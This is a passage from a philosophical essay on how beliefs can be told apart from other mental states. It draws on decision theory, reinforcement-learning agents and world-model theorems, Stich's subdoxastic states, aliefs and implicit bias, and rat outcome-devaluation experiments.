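These bets at least look strange enough to make the decision theorist suspect a mistake. He would have no such reason for suspicion if Mr Smith thought his wife had a one in two chance of dying and money would be worth half as much to him if she died. One pound if she lives would then have an expected value of 0.5 to him, and one pound if she dies would have an expected value of 0.25. A man who valued money equally in both cases but thought she had only a one in three chance of dying would value these prizes in the same two-to-one ratio. The two men would make the same bets, so the decision theorist could easily tell Mrs Smith that her husband thinks her chance of dying is one in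 three when he really thinks it is one in two.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) proves that an observer can explain a person's choices using any degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1, by adjusting her values to match. For example, suppose the woman with the mice has a degree of belief of 0.5 that the food is poisonous. Laying the bait is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to her if it is poisonous and −2 if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. An observer could say instead that her degree of belief is 0.25, but that everything matters twice as much to her if the food is poisonous and two-thirds as much if it is safe. The expected value is then 0.25 × 16 − 0.75 × 4/3, which is also 3. The same adjustment works for every other choice whose result depends on whether the food is poisonous.

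The earlier conclusion that her degree of belief was between 0.2 and 0.9 therefore assumed that the mice and her trouble mattered just as much to her whether or not the food was poisonous. This may be false, because if the food is poisonous, someone may be trying to kill her, and she may not care much about mice.

Ramsey's outcomes were whole ways the world might go, including whether the food is poisonous, so in theory his definition allows a prize's value to depend on that. But an experimenter can only offer a kettle, and he can't tell from a person's choices alone whether the kettle is worth as much to her if the food is poisonous as if it isn't. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, such as hypothetical ones. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), he also argues against other decision theorists' view that the problem can be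 solved only if the person can influence which outcome occurs.

State-dependent utility is a bigger problem for measuring beliefs than for Evans's test. Evans asked whether a person's behaviour would change with her desires, and the woman's does. If we assume she has different values, the same choices can fit a degree of belief of 0.25 instead of 0.5, but never 0, because someone who was sure the food was safe wouldn't care what would happen if it were poisonous. Her choices can also show that a belief has changed, even if they don't show how strong it is. If her values stay the same and she becomes willing to give up three times as much in the safe case for the same prize in the poisonous case, the odds she gives to poison have tripled.

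### Cached values and world models

An agent can respond correctly to a change in its desires only if it keeps information about the world separate from what it wants. Two standard designs from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error, show what happens with and without this separation.

Consider a maze with two arms. The left arm contains cheese, worth 10 to a hungry agent, and the right arm contains water, worth 4. The first design stores a cached value for each action, which is a single number saying how good that action has been. After each action it updates this number using the rule

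Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here Q(s, a) is the cached value of action a in situation s, r is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ is the situation it is in now. max Q(s′, a′) is the cached value of the best action available in s′. The learning rate α determines how far each update moves the cached value, and γ determines how much weight later rewards get. In this maze, each trip ends with cheese or water, so there are no later rewards and the rule becomes Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)].

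Suppose α is 0.5 and both cached values start at 0. Three trips left raise the left value to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and three trips right raise the right value to 2, then 3, then 3.5. The agent now prefers to go left.

The second design stores a world model. It records the probability P(s′ | s, a) that an action in one situation will lead to another, and keeps a separate record of how much reward R(s′) it gets in each. It calculates the value of an action only when it has to choose, using the equation

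Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where Σ means adding up over all the situations that the action might lead to. Going left always leads to cheese here, so its value is 1 × 10 = 10. The value of going right is 1 × 4 = 4, and this agent goes left too.

Now suppose each agent eats some cheese outside the maze and falls ill, so that cheese becomes worth 0 to it. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation and have used it to test animals. The second agent changes its record of what cheese is worth, recalculates, and goes right on its next trip. The first agent has a number for going left but no record that cheese is there, so its illness changes nothing in the table. It goes left twice more and finds the worthless cheese before it switches.

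| Trip | Cached value of left | Cached value of right | First agent goes | Calculated value of left | Calculated value of right | Second agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before devaluation | 8.75 | 3.5 | left | 10 | 4 | left |
| First after | 8.75 | 3.5 | left | 0 | 4 | right |
| Second after | 4.375 | 3.5 | left | 0 | 4 | right |
| Third after | 2.19 | 3.5 | right | 0 | 4 | right |

By the third trip the agents behave the same way again, so an experimenter has to observe them before they can learn from the worthless cheese.

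The first agent's problem is related to the problem with a single refusal. Suppose long training has given an action a cached value of 9. The action might lead nine times out of ten to something worth 10, or half the time to something worth 18. The number combines how likely a result is with how good it is, and the agent can't separate them afterwards. The number is enough for choosing between the arms as long as the agent's desires stay the same, and looking it up is quicker than recalculating it.

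The second agent's records of probability and reward play roughly the roles of belief and desire. If the agent becomes very thirsty and water is now worth 20, it will go right, using the same record of where the water is. How it acts on its record that cheese is on the left also depends on what it has recorded about the right arm. So its record of the maze meets both of Evans's conditions on a very small scale.

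A table of cached values can imitate this if it has enough rows. A programmer could give the first agent separate rows for when it is hungry, thirsty or ill from eating cheese. After enough training in each condition, the agent would choose the correct arm as soon as its condition changed. To rule this out, the experimenter must test the agent with a desire it has never had in the maze.

### What competence at many goals requires

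A table would need more rows as the number of desires increased. Researchers have disagreed about whether an agent could act well on many goals without anything like a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because an agent can use the world itself as its model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that is competent at enough different goals must have learned an accurate model, at least in the sense that someone could work the model out from the agent's behaviour.

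The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action will lead from one state to another never changes, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent is a policy, which is any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and selects a definite action. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

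A goal may require something to happen now, next or eventually. It can also consist of several steps in order, or give the agent a choice between two such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would on every goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

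Under these conditions, an observer who knows what the agent would do for each goal can estimate every transition probability P in the environment, and the error in his estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a transition has a probability of 0.5, the estimate of that probability is off by at most about 0.11 at a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1. At a depth of 501, the error is at most about 0.03, and even with a failure rate of 0.9 the estimate is within 0.1. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the error at a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 can be as much as 2 percentage points, so an agent could meet the conditions and still know nothing about a rare poison.

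The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one goal to another. Suppose the left arm of the maze now contains cheese on only 70% of trips, and the agent can return to the junction after each trip. An observer gives it the goal of going left ten times and either finding cheese at most r times or finding it more than r times. The agent has to commit to one alternative by its first action. If r is 6, the chance of finding cheese at most 6 times is about 35%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 6". If r is 7, the chance of at most 7 is about 62%, so it chooses "at most 7". The observer can infer from this switch that the probability of cheese is about 0.7. A less reliable agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

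The method resembles Ramsey's, except that the observer assigns the agent's goals instead of having to find out what it wants. The observer also assumes that the agent is competent, so the recovered probabilities are those of the real environment. This makes the theorem less directly useful as a test for belief, since beliefs can be false. A rat that wrongly expects cheese on the left is bad at getting cheese, but may still have a belief about where it is. Richens and colleagues address this by assuming instead that the agent acts nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, right or wrong. The same method then recovers that model.

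They contrast this with older theorems such as Savage's, which show how to describe an agent as maximizing the value it expects given its beliefs. An observer may be able to find beliefs and values that fit even an agent that acts at random, but those would not be evidence of anything the agent had learned.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues considered short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that the next state can satisfy. An observer can't work out any of the transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is perfect. To find cheese on its next move, an agent in the maze needs to know only which arm is more likely to contain it. It will go left whether the chances are 0.9 on the left and 0.8 on the right, or 0.02 and 0.01.

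This complicates the many-projects condition. A short-sighted agent can have many goals, such as finding cheese, finding water and avoiding both, and still never need to know how likely anything is. Goals with several steps make this knowledge necessary. But Evans never required exact probabilities. An agent that knew only which arm was more likely to contain cheese and which was more likely to contain water could still respond correctly when cheese lost its value.

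Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions of the theorem. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary, though the environment was tiny.

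*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't always see which state they are in. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate without revealing anything. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves a related result for partly hidden environments that the agent can return to for repeated attempts.

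In Cifuentes's extension, a goal may concern a state that the agent can't see, so, oddly, the agent can achieve the goal without knowing that it has. If its goals concern only what it can observe, the agent may be able to act perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

### What the theorem leaves open about internal states

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the information for a world model is in the agent's policy, which is the complete pattern of what the agent would do. The observer turns this pattern into a list of probabilities, and the agent itself may contain no such list. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan, or what the agent knows.

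The term "world model" makes this easy to miss. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for everything from learned simulators to programs that generate video, and can even view a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. A dispositionalist may be satisfied with an implicit model, since a policy is itself a set of dispositions, but a representationalist will want to know whether anything inside the agent stands for the fact that the cheese is on the left.

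Some researchers look for such representations directly by training a second program, often called a probe, to read facts such as the position of pieces in a game from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network behaves as if the facts had changed. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or partly in both. But they accept that looking inside may reveal knowledge that their own method misses. An agent that has a good world model but plans badly may fail at so many goals that nobody could recover the model from its behaviour.

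Even if the information is inside the agent, it may not be in one place. Evans's distinction between a speaker with a hundred separate dispositions and one with twenty shared ones applies here too. A table with a separate row for each of a thousand goals could satisfy the theorem, although no single state would contribute to all thousand responses.

One test is to move the cheese to the right arm while the agent watches. An agent with a single record of the cheese's location can update it and immediately act correctly on every goal that involves cheese. An agent with a thousand separate rows may have to relearn them one at a time. The theorem can't distinguish these agents, because it applies only to environments whose transition probabilities never change.

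## How beliefs combine with other beliefs, and human states that do not

The man in Evans's example who eats small doses of poison to become immune puts two beliefs together, as the mediation condition requires. Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) had already made a similar capacity one of two marks of belief. Evans was concerned with what people do and Stich with what else they come to believe, but these are closely related because one belief usually changes the effect of another on action by leading to a third. The man concludes that eating a little of the food will protect him and acts on that conclusion.

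Stich asked what separates beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He thought that people recognize the difference easily and that the psychologists of his day were wrong to ignore it.

### Three states that help to cause beliefs

Stich's first example is stored grammar. Even someone who has never studied grammar can learn to use the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" from a few examples of each, and then sort new sentences with impressive consistency. He can't explain how he does it. He hears a sentence and simply comes to believe that it is grammatical. Something in him presumably stores information about the grammar of his language. For simplicity, Stich assumed that it stores rules, although he suspected that this was false.

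His second example comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each eye a random pattern of black and white dots in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Neither pattern alone gave any clue to depth, and viewers perceived none when the two were identical. When Julesz shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or the ears. The viewers couldn't say why some dots looked nearer. Their visual systems must have measured the difference between the two images, and a state that records this difference is subdoxastic.

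In the third example, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly said she looked more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they couldn't explain why and generally couldn't point to any difference between the two. Some state in each man apparently registered the size of the pupils and led him to prefer one photograph.

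### Conscious access and inferential integration

The first of Stich's two marks is conscious access. If you ask a cooperative adult about something she believes, she will generally say that it is so. Even if she is paralysed or wants to lie, the thought will usually come to mind. Nobody has this kind of access to the stored rules of grammar, so linguists have to infer them. Stich made an exception for the unconscious beliefs that psychoanalysts describe, because some mechanism is supposed to block the usual access to them. He was much more reluctant to recognize beliefs that are inaccessible by nature.

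Hess's photographs are a harder case. Some of the men might have noticed the larger pupils if Hess had asked about them. Likewise, a woman thinking about something else can recall her mother's maiden name when someone asks. Stich thought the woman retrieves a belief she had all along, whereas the men would form a new one, perhaps with the help of the state they were already in. He needed his second mark to justify describing the two cases differently.

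Beliefs are inferentially integrated, which means that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Stich didn't mean that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe, or even that every valid inference is psychologically possible. By contrast, a subdoxastic state can lead directly to only a narrow range of beliefs, and few beliefs, if any, can lead to it. Suppose one of Hess's men believes that the girl's earlobes are larger in the retouched photograph. If he also believed that her pupils were larger, he might conclude that several of her features were. The subdoxastic state that registers the size of her pupils doesn't lead him to this conclusion.

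Grammar provides the clearest example of a state that carries the information that p but does not combine with the belief that if p then q. Let r be a rule that a linguist's brain uses whenever she listens to English, although she has no opinion about whether English has such a rule. She comes to believe that if r is correct, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Her brain already stores r, but she doesn't conclude that he is mistaken. She probably would if a colleague persuaded her that r is correct. Even a false belief in some other rule could change her opinion of Chomsky, although the accurate information in her language system does not.

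The same thing happens in vision. Suppose one of Julesz's viewers will win a prize if a certain dot falls slightly nearer her nose on the left retina than the matching dot does on the right. Her visual system may register this difference, but that won't lead her to expect the prize. If she knew enough about vision, she could infer the difference from the way the patch looks, but she would then be reasoning from a belief about its appearance. Her beliefs don't easily affect what her visual system registers either. If she learned the dot's position from a measuring instrument or from someone she trusts, her visual system would go on registering whatever it registered before.

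Gilbert Harman argued in 1973 that people use cues such as overlapping surfaces to infer how far away things are, and that this inference starts with the stimulation of the retina. Since he also held that people infer things only from beliefs, he concluded there was some reason to count retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich agreed that early vision may involve something very like inference, but he denied that only beliefs can take part in it. If psychologists called all these states beliefs, they would still need a word for the ones that combine freely and come to mind. Harman also had trouble saying what the perceiver believes. It can't be that the perceiver's retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about that.

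### Cases in which access and integration come apart

Stich suspected that the two marks go together for a reason, but he didn't know the reason. Declan Smithies thinks that only conscious access matters. In a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he starts from the fact that standards of rationality apply to beliefs and not to subdoxastic states. A linguist is not irrational if she rejects a rule that her own language system stores, but she would be if she believed both the rule and its negation.

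Smithies tests the two marks by altering Stich's example. In the first version, the linguist can bring r to mind and is disposed to judge that it is correct. She also believes that if r is correct then Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to conclude that he is. Smithies finds this irrational. He argues that if rationality requires her to draw the conclusion, then her state is a belief, even though it is isolated from her other beliefs.

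Now suppose that r combines with her other beliefs but never comes to mind. She concludes that Chomsky is mistaken, although she isn't disposed to judge that r is correct. This seems irrational too, because she ought not to draw the conclusion while she has no opinion about r. So the state that stores r doesn't rationally commit her to the conclusion, and Smithies infers that it isn't a belief. This supports his view that a belief is a disposition to make a conscious judgement.

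Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, replies that these descriptions leave out too much. Something may be obstructing the first linguist's reasoning, in which case her belief is integrated but can't have its normal effects. If her mind is built so that r can't combine with her other beliefs, it is no longer clear that she is irrational. Malmgren doubts that rationality ever requires people to do what they could do only by substantially reorganizing their minds. She also finds it implausible that, with nothing interfering, someone could believe something without even a slight tendency to reconsider it in light of evidence. If she is right about this, a disposition to judge is not enough for belief.

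The second case is also less clear than Smithies suggests. One can agree that the linguist is irrational but explain this by saying that she unconsciously believes r, reasons from it, and fails to acknowledge it. Similarly, it is natural to say that the man in Rattan's example, who doesn't realize that he thinks women are oversensitive, has a belief he won't admit to.

### Davies on beliefs and concepts

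Martin Davies proposed in 1989 that both of Stich's marks depend on the more basic requirement that a person have concepts in order to have beliefs. Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, sets out Davies's reasons and rejects the proposal.

Davies distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states by whether being in the state enables a person to think a thought with that content, which requires concepts. He thought conscious access in the ordinary sense was the wrong test. People who believe p and "if p then q" often infer q, and can give the two beliefs as their reasons, without being able to state the general rule they are following. Their commitment to the rule is still not the same kind of state as one in early vision. Conversely, a person might feel some subdoxastic state as a twinge, but the twinge would not be a belief.

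He used Evans's Generality Constraint to explain what having concepts involves. Someone who can think that the mug is chipped can also think that the plate is chipped. Because the same concept occurs in many of her thoughts, her general beliefs about chipped things bear on her belief about the mug. Concepts would therefore explain inferential integration.

A child's visual system, by contrast, may carry information about retinal disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes. But Drayson points out in *The fragmented mind* that the child can't use this concept in her thinking. She can think that the mug is chipped, and her visual system can represent a certain dot as displaced, but she can't think of anything else as displaced in that sense. Davies allowed that the states of some processing system might happen to satisfy the Generality Constraint among themselves, but the child's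 thoughts and visual states taken together do not satisfy it.

Skidelsky objects that if subdoxastic states are defined as those a person can have without the relevant concepts, perceptual experiences would count as subdoxastic. Many philosophers, including Davies, hold that a person can have an experience without having concepts for everything in it, because people can see more shades of colour than they have concepts for. But seeing a shade is a conscious state of the whole person, unlike a measurement in early vision. This is a good objection to the definition, but a weaker one to a test for belief, which needs only the claim that nobody can believe something without having the relevant concepts.

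The proposal has another weakness as a test. Skidelsky notes that any account of having a concept will probably rely on some version of the Generality Constraint. If having the concept of being chipped largely consists in being able to combine it with others in thought, then concepts don't explain much about why beliefs combine. An experimenter testing whether a creature had the concept would still have to look at how its states combined.

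Skidelsky also describes Mark Richard's argument against inferential integration. Suppose a woman believes that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and also believes that Clemens is asleep. She doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens's pen name, so she doesn't expect trouble. Both states are beliefs, yet they don't combine. Perhaps the linguist's stored rule fails to combine with her belief about Chomsky for a similar reason, because her language system represents the rule in a different form.

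The two women still differ, because the first needs only to learn that Twain is Clemens for her two beliefs to combine, while no extra belief would let the linguist reason from the stored rule. If a neuroscientist told her that her brain stores r, she might come to believe r and conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but she would be relying on what the neuroscientist told her rather than on the stored rule.

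### Delusions, aliefs and other doubtful cases

Some human states that look like beliefs have little effect on a person's other thoughts and actions. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. Suppose a patient says this with complete conviction but never looks for his real wife or calls the police, and has breakfast with the supposed impostor every morning. He believes that missing people may be in danger, but this makes no difference to what he does. His state appears to fail both of Evans's conditions.

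Smithies uses Capgras delusion as a real example of a belief that patients can bring to mind but that tends to be isolated from their other beliefs. He counts it as a belief because patients are disposed to judge it true. Malmgren thinks the isolation is probably only apparent. Researchers widely attribute the delusion to damage or malfunction, which may obstruct inferences the patient would otherwise draw.

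Malmgren's reply could make the test too easy to pass, since one could say of almost any isolated state that something was obstructing it. She admits that interference is not well understood. A defender of Evans has to distinguish removing an obstacle from giving someone a new ability. The distinction is fairly easy to draw for a patient whose beliefs about his wife combined normally until he fell ill, but nobody has a similar reason to think that something prevents Evans's rat from poisoning its enemies.

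Tamar Gendler argues that another group of states are not beliefs. A visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon knows that the glass is strong and sincerely says that she is safe, yet she trembles and sweats. Gendler attributes the trembling to an "alief", an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a certain way to how things appear. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, describes Gendler's example of a person facing a charging bull. Gendler asks whether any further information about the bull could change what the person wants to do. If it could, the person has a belief and a desire, but if it couldn't, the information and the urge form a single unit, an alief.

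This is very close to Evans's test. The visitor's alief makes her tremble whatever she believes about the glass, so the alief fails the mediation condition. It also fails the many-projects condition if the information in it can't be separated from one kind of response. Gendler adds that beliefs can change at once when the evidence does, whereas aliefs change only with habit.

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks she exaggerates this difference, because habits respond to evidence to a considerable extent and people's sincere statements often don't. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, suggests that the visitor might stop trembling if she jumped up and down on the glass and found that it held. But jumping might calm her by giving her evidence, or it might just wear out her fear. One could find out which by telling her afterwards that a steel plate had been under that panel. If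 she trembled again on the next panel, her fear would depend on what she believed about the glass and would look less like an alief.

Thompson sees no need for a new category, because philosophers can already describe such states as implicit beliefs or subdoxastic states. That may be right, but the visitor believes she is in danger if her state is an implicit belief, and doesn't if it is subdoxastic. To decide which it is, we still have to find out what her state combines with.

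Many white Americans sincerely say that black people are equally trustworthy, yet make less eye contact with them, stand further away and are less likely to hire them. According to Neil Levy, the states behind this implicit bias take part in some of the same inferences as beliefs, but not often or broadly enough to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements". In Evans's terms, they fall short on the mediation condition. They seem to do better on the many-projects condition, since they affect posture, speech and hiring, but these effects may not serve different aims, because they might all come from a single feeling of unease.

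Marley-Payne replies that implicit biases do draw on other information. An employer who reacts to the name on an application must have some idea of which names are common among black people. Experience can change biases too. Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald found in 2001 that showing people admired black figures and disliked white ones significantly reduced biased behaviour. In a 2008 study by Natalie Shook and Russell Fazio, white students who shared a room with a black student became less biased over time. Neither result settles whether the biases changed through inference or through new associations.

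Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes religious credence from factual belief. Suppose a woman says that her dead father watches over her, and talks to him at his grave, but never takes his presence into account when she has something to hide. Her state perhaps serves only mourning and remembrance. It also fails to combine with her everyday belief that anyone watching her can see what she is doing. However sincere she is, her state would be a good candidate for a religious credence rather than a factual belief. Not all religious conviction is like this. A man who refuses a blood transfusion because he thinks God forbids it acts on his conviction in a hospital and at the risk of his life.

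### How well ordinary beliefs combine

Marley-Payne argues that ordinary beliefs are patchy too, which would make patchiness a poor reason to deny that these states are beliefs. He opposes the view that only what a person would say or consciously judge counts as a belief, and he distinguishes two versions of the integration requirement that might support it. The strong version requires that a belief be able to combine with all of a person's other beliefs, while the weak version requires only that it be able to combine with enough of them.

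Marley-Payne rejects the strong version with a puzzle. Many people can't think of a four-letter English word that ends in E-N-Y, although they can spell "deny" when asked. They may also know how to spell "many", "tiny", "pony" and "puny". Together, these beliefs imply that every vowel can come before N-Y at the end of a word, but people may be unable to draw this conclusion until someone points it out. He also describes Maya, who finds her way around Brussels by picturing its streets. She can't put much of this picture into words, and if she learned in a lecture what proportion of the city is green space, she couldn't add that to the picture.

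He accepts the weak version but thinks it also admits states that people can't express. One of his examples is a point in the 2006 Wimbledon final. Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court, then two hard shots to the other side, and won the point from Nadal's weak return. The plan was suited to an opponent as fast as Nadal, and Federer had no time to deliberate consciously. But Federer could presumably have told a reporter how fast Nadal was, so the example shows unconscious use of beliefs better than it shows beliefs that their owner can't express.

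A better example is Bob, a baseball fielder who runs to where the ball will land but can't say where that is. His movements depend on what he sees of the ball and on his sense of the wind and his own speed. If he would also use the same information to get out of the ball's way, or to let it drop beside him as a trick, then his state serves different desires and depends on other information. It would then have a good claim to be a belief by Evans's standards, even though he can't report it.

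### Whether a graded condition answers the objection

Stich already treated the difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states as one of degree, and he never defended the strong version. He wrote that a belief can lead to almost any other belief and that subdoxastic states are largely isolated. Evans's condition can also be graded. The case for calling a state a belief is stronger when more of the person's other beliefs would change what it leads her to do, and when it would serve more of her desires.

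A graded condition has to count only direct connections. In Julesz's viewers, the state that registers retinal disparity causes the belief that some dots look nearer, and this belief can then help to produce almost any other. Skidelsky reports that Richard once suggested that indirect connections might count too, but if they did, the state that registers disparity would be as well integrated as the belief it causes.

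On the graded version, knowing how to spell "deny" easily counts as a belief, because it helps people write letters, solve crosswords and correct children's homework. People who can't answer the puzzle have failed to retrieve this knowledge, and a hint is enough to bring it back, whereas no hint would help the linguist reason from her stored rule. Evans had already allowed that a man may forget to use his belief that a food is poisonous. So Marley-Payne's examples do not show that a graded condition would exclude ordinary beliefs. Marley-Payne may also be right that some beliefs are inexpressible, but Evans can accept this because neither of Evans's conditions mentions speech.

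The condition is harder to apply when someone's words and actions conflict. Marley-Payne uses Schwitzgebel's case of Ben, who hears that the bridge on his way to work is closed and tells people that he will go another way. In the morning he sets off on the old route. He takes his dry cleaning because he will pass the cleaner's, and if he wants a bagel he changes course to go past the deli. Marley-Payne concludes that the state guiding him is well integrated. But these errands show only that Ben knows where the shops are, which he would happily tell anyone. He also leaves no extra time for the journey, which is better evidence that he takes the bridge to be open. Even then, he may have forgotten what he heard about the bridge.

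Juliet, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, is an academic who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that the races are equally intelligent, yet she gives black students lower grades and is surprised when one does well. Forgetting can't explain her case. Keith Frankish, in a comment on Marley-Payne's paper, says she has contradictory beliefs in two separate systems of reasoning. One guides her when she reflects and the other when she doesn't, and each needs to combine only with other beliefs in its own system. He thinks the difference matters in practice because argument is more likely to change the first belief than the second.

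Marley-Payne thinks two systems are too few. He prefers to say that a person believes something relative to a task, so that Juliet can believe in equality when debating but not when marking essays. Drayson describes similar proposals, including David Lewis's account of his own mistake about Princeton. Lewis had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations.

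This works well for Lewis, because each of his fragments served many purposes and he could bring them together once he noticed the problem. But some tasks are much narrower. Drayson explains that we could describe someone looking at an optical illusion as believing, for the purpose of seeing, that the light comes from above, and for more general purposes that it comes from below. Stich called states like the first subdoxastic. If serving a single task is enough for belief, Evans's rat believes, for the purpose of choosing what to eat, that the food is poisonous. To deny that the rat has this belief, a theory of this kind would have to say how many tasks a belief must serve, which brings back the many-projects condition.

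## Experiments on whether animals act on beliefs

Evans's rat has a real counterpart in what psychologists call learned taste aversion. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, Garcia (1981) recalls the experiment on it that he and Koelling published in 1966. They let thirsty rats drink from a spout, and each lick produced either a sweet taste or a clicking light. They punished the drinking with either a shock to the feet or X-rays that made the rats ill. The shocked rats avoided the water that came with the clicking light but not the sweet water, and the sick rats did the reverse. Garcia and other colleagues later got the same result with hungry rats and food pellets. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a certain taste.

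A person could easily come to believe that water from a flashing spout had made her ill. Rats seem to have been poor at learning this, although they quickly learned to fear the same light when a shock followed it. They were very good at connecting illness with taste. The aversion hardly weakened when 30 minutes passed between a sweet drink and a drug that causes vomiting, and rats that Garcia's group first tested a month after the illness avoided the taste just as strongly.

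Garcia thought that illness changes how much a rat likes a flavour. When rats learn to use a flavour to avoid a shock, the flavour becomes a sign that a shock is coming, but he argued that rats that fall ill after tasting a flavour simply dislike it. Measuring how much the rats drink doesn't distinguish the two cases, but a rat that tastes the flavour again after being ill gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor. Liking can also increase. When Garcia's group gave sweet water to rats deficient in the vitamin thiamine and then injected them with thiamine, the rats drank more of the sweet water from then on.

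If Garcia is right, Evans's rat is like the woman who refuses a meal because she hates the taste, and its illness has changed something closer to a desire than to a belief. But retching shows only that the rat dislikes the flavour. It might also expect to be ill, as people who have had food poisoning usually do. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson later tested this with a method Dickinson had helped develop to study a different question, whether an animal that works for a reward acts on a belief about what its action will bring.

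### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether an animal acts on beliefs and desires. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they restate their main idea that researchers should explain an action this way only with experimental evidence that a belief and a desire combined rationally to produce it. The belief must be about what the action causes, and the desire must be for that result. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on what the animal has learned about whether the action causes the reward. The desire criterion requires the action to depend also on how much the animal now wants the reward.

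Experimenters can test whether an animal believes that an action brings a reward by breaking the link between the two. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then receives the food whether or not it presses. Animals press less often after this change, as expected if they had believed that pressing brought food and then learned that it makes no difference. But an agent with cached values could do the same, because its cached value for not pressing would gradually rise to match its value for pressing as it gained experience of free food. Changing what the animal wants distinguishes more sharply between an agent with beliefs and one with cached values, so experimenters have relied heavily on tests of the desire criterion.

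These criteria are weaker than Evans's. Suppose a rat has a record of what a lever does, but can use that record only to press the lever when it wants food. The record could meet both criteria, because the rat would stop pressing if the lever stopped working or if the rat no longer wanted the food. Evans would also ask whether the rat could use the record for another purpose, such as keeping food away from a rival.

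### Outcome devaluation step by step

Adams and Dickinson reported the first outcome devaluation experiment of this kind in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that the rats also received a second type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then created a taste aversion to one of the two types by letting the rats eat it and making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. After several such pairings, the rats ate less of it. For some rats this was the earned type, and for others it was the free type. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free ones.

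This comparison controls for the possibility that illness makes rats less active or wary of the place where they ate. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food they had eaten there. They differed only in whether the lever had produced that food, so their different rates of pressing must have depended on something they had learned about what the lever did.

The lever produces nothing during the test because a rat with only a cached value could otherwise learn from the disliked pellets to stop pressing, as in the maze example. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* therefore treats the first opportunity to act after devaluation as decisive. An animal that acts for the sake of a goal should decline to act even at that first opportunity.

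Experimenters can also devalue a reward without illness, by letting the animal have as much of it as it wants. The animal first learns to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution, and then gets unlimited access to one of the two rewards. If it acts for the sake of its goals, it should now prefer the action that earns the other reward. The animal serves as its own comparison, because if it were merely tired or unwell, it should do less of both.

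Evans chose the rat's aversion as his example of a state that falls short of belief. In the original procedure, experimenters use the same aversion to change the rat's desire for the pellet, and so test whether the rat believes that pressing the lever brings the pellet.

Rats usually don't stop pressing the lever altogether. Dickinson wrote in 1985 that their pressing seemed to depend on knowledge of how the action related to the goal. But *minor action puzzle*, a set of lecture slides, also quotes his later comment that some pressing persisted in the test, apparently unaffected by devaluation. He and his colleagues suspected that this remaining pressing was habitual.

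### How the same action becomes a habit

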